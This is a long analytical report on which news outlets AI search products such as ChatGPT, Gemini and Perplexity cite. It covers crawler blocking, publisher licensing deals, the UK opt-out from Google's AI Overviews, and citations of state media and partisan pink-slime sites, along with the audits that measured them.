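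Blocks do not explain Perplexity's results, since the BBC also bars Perplexity's crawlers and had threatened to sue the company in June 2025. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity says that it respects robots.txt and has updated its agreements with outside crawling companies so that they do too. Either account would explain how a model could cite a site that had barred Perplexity's own crawler.

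The BBC's absence did not widen the range of outlets. The leading outlet received an average of 32% of news links in the two products without the BBC and 36% in the two with it. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used IPPR's figures to calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so the BBC's 41% of news links in AI Overviews contributes 41², or 1,681. Nielsen puts the threshold for a highly concentrated market at about 2,000.

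News sources were far more concentrated in all four AI products than in any route to online news in British data from 2017, including search engines, social media and direct visits to news sites. Nielsen acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. The 2017 data mostly record what people read, whereas IPPR's figures record what AI products linked to in response to test queries.

### Why the results can look political

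ChatGPT cited *The Guardian*, a left-leaning newspaper, in 58 of the 100 answers. It cited four right-leaning outlets much less often: *The Telegraph* in four answers, the broadcaster GB News in three, *The Sun* in one and the *Daily Mail* in none. This difference looks like a political preference.

Differences in access could produce the same pattern. Suppose an AI product cites the top search result for each of 100 questions, and that result is from the BBC 50 times, *The Guardian* 25 times and *The Telegraph* 25 times. If the BBC blocks the product and *The Telegraph* has a paywall it can't get past, the product will cite the next result it can read. If that is always a *Guardian* article, *The Guardian* will get all 100 citations, even though the product doesn't select sources by their politics.

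*The Guardian* does have such advantages. Its website is free to read, and a contract lets ChatGPT use its journalism in short summaries and extracts. *The Telegraph* charges for most of its articles. The *Financial Times* has a strict paywall but also a contract with OpenAI, and it was ChatGPT's fourth most cited news outlet, after *The Guardian*, Reuters and *The Independent*.

Access does not account for all of these results, since a contract with OpenAI can't explain *The Guardian*'s first place in Gemini. GB News, *The Sun* and the *Daily Mail* offer much of their content free, so paywalls are a weak explanation for their low numbers. They may have blocked OpenAI's crawlers, ranked low in its search index or covered fewer of the stories in the queries. The model may also have cited them less often because of their reputation or politics. Counts of four, three, one and zero in 100 answers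 could easily differ by chance, so their order means little, but the gap between any of them and *The Guardian*'s count is much too large to be due to chance.

Two further checks would narrow down the possible explanations. The Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, could show which of these outlets blocked OpenAI's crawlers in October 2025. Running the same 100 queries on an ordinary search engine would show how often each outlet had a relevant article that ranked well. If GB News allowed the crawlers and ranked high in the results, a preference in the model would become more plausible.

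### How many news sites block AI search

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 45% of reputable news sites barred ChatGPT-User from the whole site in May 2025, up from about 1% in September 2023. Their sample was roughly 3,300 working sites that the rating website MBFC rated highly for credibility and factual reporting. In January 2025, 39% of the sites barred PerplexityBot. Training crawlers face more blocks. In May 2025, 53% of the sites barred GPTBot, and 60% barred at least one AI crawler of some kind.

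The 45% is the share that block ChatGPT-User, the program that opens pages for ChatGPT's users. The share blocking OAI-SearchBot, which supplies the search index, may differ. The figure for news outlets in general is also lower, because less reputable sites rarely block. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 outlets of all kinds rated by MBFC and found that 34.2% blocked GPTBot in September 2025. In every category they compared, fewer outlets blocked ChatGPT-User than GPTBot, so the overall share blocking ChatGPT-User must have been below 34.2%.

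In a study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, 60% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler through robots.txt, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. But the misinformation sites are less open than their robots.txt files suggest. When the researchers requested homepages under the name ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused. When they used the name Anthropic-AI, 18% of reputable sites and 10% of misinformation sites refused. Some owners may not have chosen to block bots, since a hosting company's default settings can do so.

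Despite these blocks, AI products still cite mostly reliable news outlets. In Yang's data from spring 2025, when most reputable sites already blocked at least one AI crawler, around nine in ten rated news citations went to high-quality outlets. Enough good outlets stay open, or search systems rank them high enough, to make up for those that block.

### Whether blocking differs by political lean

Outlets in the political centre block AI crawlers most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared how outlets block GPTBot, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and, separately, audience scores from Twitter.

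| Share that bars GPTBot, September 2025 | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets, by MBFC rating | 19.6% | 58.0% | 4.1% |
| Websites of all kinds, by audience | 7.3% | 18.5% | 7.0% |

Left-leaning outlets are almost five times as likely as right-leaning ones to block GPTBot when outlets are classified by MBFC's ratings, but there is practically no difference when they are classified by audience. The audience scores cover about 15,200 websites, many of them not news, and the range classed as centre is wide, from −0.5 to +0.5.

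Reliability may explain part of why the outlets that MBFC rates as right-leaning block AI crawlers less often. Of the outlets that MBFC rates high for factual reporting, 55.4% block GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it rates low. If more of the right-leaning outlets on its list have low factual ratings, part of the gap would be unrelated to politics.

Given these figures, blocking is a poor explanation for the left lean that Yang and others found in citations. If there were equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, and they blocked AI search at the MBFC rates, about 80% of the left-leaning outlets and 96% of the right-leaning ones would remain available. Choosing at random among those would produce 54% right-leaning citations. The real effect on search is probably smaller, because GPTBot collects training data and outlets block ChatGPT-User less often.

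Averages across thousands of outlets may be a poor guide to a particular country, however. If a product gives a third of its news links to one outlet, that outlet's decision on blocking will affect it far more than the decisions of hundreds of small sites. Popular websites also block more often. Worldwide, 25.2% of the thousand most popular sites bar GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the top million. In Britain, the choices of the BBC and a few national newspapers could shift citations politically left or right. Openly accessible state and partisan sites may gain some of the citations that these outlets give up.

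### The UK opt-out from AI Overviews

British publishers can now opt out of Google's AI Overviews and stay in its ordinary search results. The Competition and Markets Authority imposed this rule on 3 June 2026, using its powers over companies with entrenched market power. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google must not lower a publisher's search ranking for opting out. The rule also lets publishers keep their content from being used to fine-tune AI models.

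The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also obliges Google to attribute publishers' content clearly and to give them figures on how users engage with it in AI features. It does not make Google pay for the content. In January, the CMA said it would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding whether to act on payment terms.

Google has until early March 2027 to comply in full, but much of the system is already running. Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google's AI visibility push complicates the opt-out* reports that Google made the opt-out control available to websites worldwide on 31 August 2026. For now, the control covers all of Google's AI search features together, so a publisher can't leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode. Controls for individual pages are due by 3 March 2027, after which a newspaper could withhold its investigations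 and still let Google summarise its football reports.

Publishers were slow to use the control. Chris Dicker, who runs the publisher Candr Media, told Digiday that "everyone is holding off" until Google revealed how many clicks its AI features send to their sites. Google released those figures worldwide on 1 December 2026, two days before the CMA's deadline for British publishers, according to the Polish article *Google pokazuje w Search Console kliknięcia z odpowiedzi AI w wyszukiwarce*.

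Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally* reports that some publishing executives and search consultants doubt the click figures will decide who opts out. One reason is that some publishers now sell other companies their influence over what AI answers say. A publisher that opts out would lose that business as well as the clicks.

Google is also starting to show each publisher how often AI answers to a group of similar queries link to its site. Google gives the figure in bands of 20 percentage points, and only for groups in which the site appeared more than 100 times. Auditors would learn a lot if publishers pooled this data, because it comes from real users' queries.

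The opt-out will make audits of AI Overviews harder to compare over time. In IPPR's test, the BBC received 41% of the news links in AI Overviews. If the BBC opted out, the mix of outlets could change suddenly even if Google's model did not. An audit therefore needs to record which major publishers had opted out on the day of the test.

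## Publisher licensing deals and their effect on citations

Some publishers sell AI companies access to their journalism instead of blocking it. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) counts 91 confirmed deals between AI companies and news publishers from 2023 to July 2026. Most of the terms are confidential, but some prices have become public. Meta reportedly pays News Corp up to $50 million a year, and Amazon pays *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. For other terms, outsiders mostly rely on press releases, which describe them in a few sentences.

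Citations alone aren't enough to tell whether an AI product cites a publisher more often because of a licensing deal or because the model itself tends to select that publisher.

### What the deals allow

A licensing deal can let an AI company train models on a publisher's articles, show parts of them in answers, or receive new articles directly. Training rights are the least connected to citations, because most cited pages come from live searches.

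OpenAI's early deals often let it train its models on publishers' content. When it announced deals with *Le Monde* and Prisa Media, the Spanish owner of *El País*, OpenAI said the Associated Press contributed to training its models. According to *OpenAI Licenses News Archives*, the *Financial Times* let OpenAI search, index and train on its articles, including paywalled ones, and let ChatGPT cite, summarise and link to them. Axios' *Time strikes licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024) reports that *Time* licensed 101 years of archives for both training and answers, as well as its new articles.

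More recent announcements emphasise displaying publishers' content. Under an April 2025 deal, ChatGPT shows summaries, quotes and links from *The Washington Post* (OpenAI, 2025). The Indian Express reports that its September 2026 deal covers summaries and excerpts from live and archived articles in seven languages. OpenAI announced a similar deal with *Le Figaro* on 18 November 2026. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, thinks training is becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

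Publishers don't need a deal to appear in ChatGPT's search results, since any public website can appear there, according to OpenAI's help page *Publishers and Developers*. Partners can also supply content directly, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) lists as a source alongside outside search providers. This would let ChatGPT use an article that its crawler couldn't reach.

### Whether partners rank higher

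In 2024, the trade publication Adweek reported that an OpenAI pitch deck offered publishers priority placement in ChatGPT. OpenAI disputed the report. When ChatGPT search launched that October, OpenAI's Adam Fry told The Verge that partners "won't be automatically given higher priority in queries", as the journalism institute Poynter (2024) noted.

OpenAI's later statements are less direct. Varun Shetty, its vice president of media partnerships, said in January 2026 that personalisation should lead ChatGPT to show a more diverse set of publishers, including niche ones (Arnould, 2026, *OpenAI’s 2026*). In June, he said OpenAI would learn over time which sources its users prefer (Tobitt, 2026, *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*). He also said that OpenAI chose its partners by looking at the countries where many people used ChatGPT and seeking a few trusted, high-quality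 publishers in each. Such publishers would probably have been cited often even without a deal.

The most specific evidence of better placement comes from David Konitzny, a researcher at the Berlin company Peec AI, who analyzed the configuration of ChatGPT's news search. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Plays Favorites With 20+ Publishers*, he found a field that marks 12 publishers, with 43 domains between them, as "providers". ChatGPT receives their articles as ready-made summaries, which rank ahead of the text snippets it receives from ordinary websites. In a sample of 1,000 cases, partner summaries filled 70% of the first three positions but 23% of positions seven to ten.

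The owner of a link-building agency wrote this second-hand account of one researcher's interpretation. OpenAI has not commented on it. If Konitzny is right, Fry's statement could still be literally true, because the ranking might favour summaries over snippets regardless of who has a contract. A model that mostly cites the first few results would then cite partners more often even if it were not biased towards them.

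### Partners in Yang's data

In spring 2025, OpenAI's models cited OpenAI's partners far more than other companies' models did. The table lists the partners among the 20 news outlets that OpenAI's models cited most in Yang's audit. It omits Reuters, whose deal is harder to classify. A dash means the outlet was outside that company's top 20.

| | Deal public by | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
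| Associated Press | 2023 | 12.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| *Financial Times* | October 2024 | 7.0% | – | – |
| Axios | January 2025 | 6.7% | – | – |
| *Time* | June 2024 | 3.9% | – | – |
| *El País* (Prisa) | October 2024 | 2.5% | – | – |
| *AS* (Prisa) | October 2024 | 2.4% | – | – |
| *The Atlantic* | October 2024 | 1.5% | – | – |
| TechRadar (Future) | June 2026 | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| *Le Monde* | October 2024 | 0.8% | – | – |
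| *The Guardian* | February 2025 | 0.6% | – | – |
| Business Insider (Axel Springer) | October 2024 | 0.4% | – | 0.9% |

The dates are the earliest the announcements and partner lists establish, so some deals may be older. Tobitt's June 2026 list includes TechRadar's owner, Future, but doesn't show whether Future had signed by the time of Yang's data. OpenAI announced its deal with Axios in January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and its deal with the *Guardian* a month later (OpenAI, 2025).

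The first nine outlets received 38.1% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and all eleven received 39.1%. In Yang's lists for the other companies, the twentieth and last outlet had 0.9% of Google's news citations and 0.8% of Perplexity's, so no unlisted outlet can have had more. Even if every unlisted partner had matched the twentieth outlet, the eleven would have had about 12% of Google's news citations and 9% of Perplexity's. Their share from OpenAI's models was at least three times as large.

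This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it starts from the outlets that OpenAI's models cited most. Any outlet chosen that way will tend to do worse elsewhere, whether or not it has a deal. A fairer test would start from all of OpenAI's partners. When ChatGPT search launched, they also included Condé Nast, Dotdash Meredith, Hearst, News Corp and Vox Media, but none of these publishers' titles reached the top 20 for OpenAI's models, so a deal doesn't guarantee a high rank.

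Partners may also gain when other outlets are cited less, because the citations those outlets would have received go to other sources. *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI, received 1.7% of Perplexity's news citations but was not in OpenAI's top 20. When Poynter's Alex Mahadevan asked ChatGPT about the *South Florida Sun Sentinel* in November 2024, its response cited legal proceedings as the reason it couldn't provide excerpts. He got a similar response about *The New York Times*.

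Yang's data came through OpenAI's API, which may not use partner content the same way ChatGPT's website does. In the German study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, two Axel Springer sites had a far larger share of references on the website than through the API. The sites were equally famous in both cases, so this gap is better evidence of a deal's effect than their high share alone. However, the website and the API may differ in other ways.

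The deals could also affect the political lean of the citations. *El País*, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde*, which Yang labels left-leaning, make up a third of the left-leaning citations from OpenAI's models. If the deals raised these outlets' share, they also moved the citations to the left, even if OpenAI had no political aim. But OpenAI also has deals with News Corp, which owns the conservative *New York Post*, so its choice of partners doesn't consistently favour the left.

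### Whether Reuters had a deal

Reuters had some agreement with OpenAI before Yang's data begin, but its terms are unclear. OpenAI named Reuters as a partner on 31 October 2024. The next day, Poynter counted Reuters among the outlets without an OpenAI deal, saying that the agency's agreements were with Microsoft and Meta. FT Strategies, a consultancy, lists a relationship between Reuters and OpenAI but gives no terms.

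Thomson Reuters, the parent company of Reuters, announced in February 2024 that it was licensing its news archive to AI companies (Roush, 2024, *Reuters parent reports better-than-expected earnings*). Its chief executive, Steve Hasker, has since said that its AI deals cover only archive text and exclude the news feed (Tobitt, *Thomson Reuters boss says AI licensing deals only involve archive text*). If so, a live feed can't explain why OpenAI's models cited Reuters so often. However, Konitzny's list of providers includes Reuters, which suggests that ChatGPT received some Reuters articles as summaries by 2026. Hasker's statement and this inference could both be true if the archive includes recent reports.

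If an auditor counts Reuters as a partner, the partners' share of OpenAI's news citations rises from 39.1% to 61.9%.

OpenAI also promotes some outlets for reasons that may be unrelated to licensing. Fortune (2024) reports that, from election day in November 2024, ChatGPT users who asked about voting results would see a message directing them to sources such as the Associated Press, Reuters and local election boards. A similar instruction within the search system could raise an outlet's share of citations whether or not the outlet had a licensing deal.

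### Counts of partner citations

The day after ChatGPT search launched, Mahadevan counted the first 100 links in his searches and found that 68 went to OpenAI's partners. When he asked about news in Florida cities, ChatGPT linked to the *New York Post*, *The Sun* and *People*, all owned by partners, and to none of the state's largest newspapers. This was a small test of a new product by one person, but the *New York Post*'s fame does not easily explain why ChatGPT cited it for local news in Florida.

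In *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?*, BuzzStream, which sells public relations software, examined about 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google products, about 14% of them to news sites. BuzzStream found that OpenAI's partners supplied 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, while Google's only confirmed partner, the Associated Press, supplied 0.77% of the news citations in Google's products. The difference reveals little, because BuzzStream counted 17 partners for OpenAI and one for Google. Comparing the 17 partners' share of news citations in ChatGPT with their share in Google's products would be more useful.

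BuzzStream's other figures suggest that this share was substantial. Seven of the ten most-cited news domains in the study belonged to OpenAI's partners. Across all four products, 2.94% of news citations went to partners. If that figure counts each company's partners only in its own products, ChatGPT supplied 8% of the news citations and Google's products supplied the other 92%. In that case, OpenAI's partners could hardly have led the overall ranking unless Google's products also cited them often.

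Vince Nero, writing for BuzzStream, doubts that licensing deals affect citations, because the announcements typically describe using data for training. He overlooks the many OpenAI deals that cover displaying publishers' content.

OtterlyAI and PressRanger used more data and compared more products. They matched their list of deals with 129.3 million citations from seven AI products in June 2026 and calculated the average number of citations per cited news page. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since OtterlyAI sells tools for tracking AI citations and PressRanger sells public relations software. The table shows results for publishers that had signed with the product's owner and for publishers that had no deal.

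| | Citations per cited page for the owner's partners |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% more (10.2 against 6.9) |
| Copilot | More, but so did publishers licensed by other companies |
| Perplexity | About the same |
| Google AI Overviews | Slightly fewer |
| Google AI Mode and Gemini | No advantage |

On Copilot, publishers that had signed with OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity received 61% to 85% more citations per page than publishers without deals. OtterlyAI and PressRanger attribute this to the publishers' size. Claude was the only product on which publishers with any deal had no advantage.

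ChatGPT's 48% could partly reflect size as well, so the publishers that had signed only with OpenAI are more informative. They received 112% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT, and 45% more on the other products. If they would have had the same 45% lead on ChatGPT without a deal, their extra advantage there is about 46% (2.12/1.45). This is the best estimate of a deal's effect in these studies, but it would be too high if ChatGPT's search index happened to favour the kinds of magazines and websites that OpenAI signed.

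The measure also leaves out pages that the products never cited, so it could hide a benefit from a deal. Suppose a publisher has 100 pages with ten citations each, and a deal leads ChatGPT to cite another 100 pages twice each. The publisher's total rises from 1,000 to 1,200 citations, but its average per cited page falls from ten to six.

Few of the citations to licensed publishers concern current events. Lists of the best products, buying guides and reviews received 58.8% of these citations, and dated news articles received 5.1%. The companies' press release, Press Ranger and OtterlyAI (2026), gives 46.9% for what seem to be the same commercial categories and doesn't explain the difference. Even if licensing deals increase citations of car reviews, they may not affect answers about an election.

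### Why fame gets in the way

AI companies choose partners that people already know and that other websites link to, and search engines tend to rank such sites highly. Partners can therefore receive more citations than other outlets even if the deals have no effect. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared AI citations with web traffic for 4,584 news domains and found that citations were more concentrated than traffic. An auditor could use such data to test whether partners receive more citations than unlicensed outlets with similar traffic, which would help separate the effect of a deal from the effect of being well known. Traffic isn't a complete measure of how well known an outlet is, though, because people may read one outlet for its crosswords and search engines may rank another highly for its reporting.

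Citation counts also vary widely among partners, which suggests that a deal has a limited effect by itself. The search-marketing company Ahrefs analyzed 5.5 million American ChatGPT answers and found, according to *Entrepreneur*, that *Vogue*, *Car and Driver* and TechRadar each received more than 31,000 citations, *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* about 25,000 each, and *The Atlantic* only 724. The mix of questions must explain much of this, since people ask ChatGPT for help choosing a car more often than they ask for an essay.

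### Deals and accurate citation

A deal also doesn't ensure that an AI product credits the right article. In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search products excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked them to identify the article, publisher and web address. *Columbia Journalism Review*'s "AI Search Has a Citation Problem" reports that the products answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, although a Google search found every original within the first three results.

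*Time*, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the chatbots identified most accurately. But ChatGPT identified only one of the ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner, Hearst, is an OpenAI partner, and it gave no web address for that one. Perplexity Pro cited copies on other sites for three of the ten articles from its partner the *Texas Tribune*. A count by domain would not credit those citations to the *Tribune*. The results for a single outlet are rough because there were only ten excerpts per publisher and one attempt at each.

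### Comparing citations before and after a deal

The best way to isolate a deal's effect is to follow one outlet from before it signs until after, both on the product whose owner it signs with and on rival products. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If *s* is the outlet's share of a product's news citations, the estimated effect of an OpenAI deal is

$$E = \frac{s_{\text{ChatGPT, after}} \,/\, s_{\text{ChatGPT, before}}}{s_{\text{rivals, after}} \,/\, s_{\text{rivals, before}}}$$

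In an invented example, an auditor asks the same French news questions every week. After the licensing deal, *Le Figaro*'s share of citations rises from 2% to 3% on ChatGPT and from 2% to 2.4% on rival products. Its share grows by a factor of 1.5 on ChatGPT and 1.2 on the rivals, so the deal increases its share on ChatGPT by 25% (1.5/1.2 = 1.25). A run of scoops that made *Le Figaro* better known would raise its share on all the products, so that effect would largely cancel out of the ratio.

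Comparing ChatGPT with rival products doesn't rule out a ChatGPT update that favoured French newspapers in general as the cause, so the auditor should repeat the calculation for French papers that didn't sign a deal. If their shares on ChatGPT also rose by 25% relative to the rival products, the deal probably had no effect.

Publishers sign deals at different times, which makes it easier to test whether the deals affect citations. The *Financial Times* was an OpenAI partner by October 2024 and announced a deal with Google in February 2026 (Roush, 2026, *FT signs AI deal with Google*). If deals raise citations, the newspaper's share of citations should have risen in Google's products after February 2026 but not in ChatGPT. Brazil's *Folha* is a less useful case because its deal with OpenAI also settled its lawsuit against the company (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*), so the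 end of the lawsuit could explain any rise in its citations.

The announcement date may also differ from the date when a publisher's articles start reaching the product. The publisher may unblock the company's crawlers at the same time, so the auditor should save copies of the publisher's robots.txt file throughout the test to avoid mistaking better access for better placement.

Most existing data are too thin to show whether licensing deals affect citations. Yang's data cover seven weeks, about five before *The Washington Post* signed with OpenAI and two and a half after. OpenAI's models made roughly 7,700 news citations over the whole period. If these were spread evenly over time, an outlet with a 0.4% share would have received about ten after the signing date, too few to detect any but a very large effect. Ahrefs publishes a monthly ranking of the sites that ChatGPT cites most (Ong, 2026,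 *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*), but it covers only American queries and 50 sites.

ChatGPT's citations can also change greatly while a deal is in force. Entrepreneur reports that Reddit, another OpenAI partner, appeared in about one in five ChatGPT answers in March 2026 and one in 43 by late September. A publisher that signed with OpenAI that summer could have gained or lost citations for reasons unrelated to its contract.

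## State media and partisan local-news sites in AI answers

Outlets that aim to persuade readers rarely charge them for access. Siskind (2026) points out in *AI-Amplified Narratives* that state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China are free to read, while many leading Western newspapers have paywalls or block AI companies' crawlers.

Open access helps a site most on subjects that few other sites cover. A search about the war in Ukraine can draw on thousands of articles, but a search about one US House candidate may find only the candidate's own website, a paywalled local paper and whatever else mentions the name. *How to Solve AI's Community News Problem* (Waldman, 2025) cites Northwestern University research that found some 3,500 American newspapers, almost 40% of the total, have closed since 2005. Waldman runs a group that campaigns for local journalism and wants AI companies to invest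 in it. Where the local paper has closed, a political group can supply the missing coverage with a dozen articles.

Some sites look like local newspapers but don't make clear to readers that political groups pay for them. Journalists call these sites "pink slime", after a cheap filler in processed meat. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) describes a network of at least 51, with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times, that mixed items about local sports teams with articles promoting Democrats. Conservatives have run a much larger operation. According to the Tow Center's *“Pink Slime” Partisan journalism and the future of local news*, most pink slime sites belong to the extended Metric Media network of more than 1,100, which has ties to conservative and pro-business groups, and most do no local reporting.

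A model can easily mistake a partisan local-news site for a newspaper. A search result may not show who funds the site, so the model would have to run another search to find out, and the answer may not be public. State outlets also imitate legitimate media and write their pages to rank well in searches, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

### Partisan sites in election answers

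In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots in Politico. According to *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, NewsGuard chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning pink slime sites and based its questions on their recent stories. Of the chatbots' 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site. The percentages below come from Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), and the counts are calculated from them, assuming 24 answers per chatbot.

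| | Answers citing a partisan site | Count out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but most of the other gaps amount to a few answers and could be due to chance. Of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site, only one told the reader that the site was partisan.

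NewsGuard asked about subjects that it knew the pink slime sites had covered, so the 48.2% measures how often a chatbot cites such a site when the site has a relevant page. That rate is useful to know because the sites' owners try to create that situation. The share across all election answers may differ, because it must also depend on how often voters ask about those subjects.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. That could explain the gap, but so could a model that favoured left-leaning sites.

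NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells source ratings and, in June 2026, launched a chatbot that competes with those it audits. Microsoft responded that Copilot bases its answers on high-quality search results and encourages users to check the sources. The other six companies did not comment.

A month later, NPR found a different network. When it asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, 19 responses, about half, cited a site from the network. Asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon calls itself a local news site and labels its pages as news articles in their source code, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. These details come from a second-hand account, Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited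 Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat. Each candidate is also the sole subject of a second site, which publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for them. The ten sites belong to a group of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight identified, and most of the candidates the group promotes are Democrats. NPR could not find out who runs the sites.

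AI answers also cite right-leaning publishers. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude and an army*, quotes *Washington Post* tests of the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide that one man controls. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used voter guides from nonprofit groups, but in the *Post*'s second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief. This shift could have happened without a change to the model, since a new site can rise in the search index. A finding that a chatbot avoids a site may therefore be out of date within weeks.

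These results don't necessarily conflict with the Senate-race study, in which the models' most-used news outlets were all national. Senate races attract far more national coverage than House races, and a site can appear in many answers without being any model's most-used outlet.

### State media in foreign-policy answers

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and published the results in May 2026. The chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers on foreign policy, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The share was 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. If all four answered the same number of foreign-policy questions, Claude and Gemini averaged about 22%.

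Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from foreign-policy experts. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article by one of those experts, calls the roughly 12,500 responses "expert-judged", which could suggest that people read them all. A grading model can easily recognise a link to RT, so the state-media figures are probably more reliable than Forum AI's verdicts on bias. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

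Siskind's study, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) published in March 2026, gives an even higher figure of 57%. FDD is a Washington think tank that calls itself nonpartisan. It is hawkish on Iran, Russia and China and supports Israel, so it has a stake in which outlets count as propaganda.

Siskind and her colleagues put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in October and November 2025. They used the chatbots' public websites and started a new conversation for each question. About a third of the questions were neutral, and the rest favoured one side or the other. Every prompt ended with "Cite your sources." FDD's regional experts then judged by hand which cited sources were "state-aligned", meaning that they promote a government's agenda and lack editorial independence.

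Siskind describes the 57% as a share of responses, but it may be a share of questions. She also reports that the models cited Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, "52 percent of the time", with 228 citations in total. Her appendix lists 171 questions, which would give 513 answers from three models, so 228 citations could appear in at most 44% of the answers. The 52% may instead be the share of questions for which at least one model cited Al Jazeera. If the 57% is also a share of questions, the share of individual answers citing state-aligned media was probably lower.

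The figure also depends on which sources FDD put on its list. Al Jazeera was the third most cited source in the study, after Wikipedia and Congress.gov, and Siskind classes it as propaganda because of its Qatari funding, its ties to the ruling family and the lack of press freedom in Qatar. The list also includes the *South China Morning Post* and Singapore's Channel News Asia. Classifying these outlets as news organisations with limited independence, rather than as propaganda, would produce a lower percentage from the same answers.

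In one test, 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine led to citations of TASS, the Russian state news agency, or Pravda, a network of fake news portals that republish Russian government material. Claude cited Pravda when asked for the latest casualty figures, although none of the first 100 Google results for that question came from Pravda.

That comparison with Google starts from an answer in which a chatbot had already cited the site, so it tends to make AI look worse than ordinary search. In a fairer test, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines the same 30 questions, each based on a false story from China, Iran or Russia. For the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. The chatbots debunked the false stories about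 three quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the search results did. AI summaries above search results left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did.

### Citing a source for its facts or for its views

An answer can cite a state outlet as evidence that something happened or as an example of what a government claims. Claude cited Pravda as evidence for casualty figures, which is a problem because the reader has no reason to trust them. But one of Siskind's questions was "What are Russia's stated justifications for the invasion?" Her list of state-aligned sources includes the Kremlin's website and the Russian foreign ministry, which are the best places to find those justifications. A careful answer to that question would link to them and would count towards the 57%.

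A chatbot may also cite state media to warn about them. When asked in NPR's test how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

An auditor has to read the sentence each link supports to tell these uses apart. They could record whether the sentence states a fact on the outlet's authority, reports the outlet's position or disputes its claim. The headline percentages from Forum AI and FDD combine all three uses, so neither measures how often the chatbots relied on state media for facts.

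The distinction is harder to apply to pink slime. An article in the Kalamazoo Beacon may describe McCann's plan as accurately as his campaign website would, and a chatbot can reasonably link to a campaign site for a candidate's position. But the reader takes the Beacon for an independent newspaper that looked at all the candidates. If McCann's opponent has a similar plan but no site like the Beacon promoting it, the chatbot may also describe McCann as more concerned about affordability.

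### Why other audits find so few low-quality sources

Around nine in ten of the rated news citations in Yang's data went to high-quality outlets, and Ceron and colleagues found that at most 2.5% of the rated sources that their models retrieved had low credibility. These figures are compatible with those from NewsGuard, FDD and Forum AI, mainly because they are shares of links or pages, while the others are shares of answers or questions. If a fraction *p* of a product's links go to a certain kind of site, and each answer has *n* independently chosen links, the share of answers with at least one such link is

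$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If *p* is 2%, a product that gives 1.8 links per answer, like OpenAI's models in Yang's data, would cite such a site in about 4% of its answers. A product that gives 14.7 links, like ChatGPT's website in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, would do so in 26%. By the same formula, ChatGPT could reach Forum AI's figure of 51% if only about 5% of its links went to state media. The share of links would have to be higher if those links cluster in the same answers.

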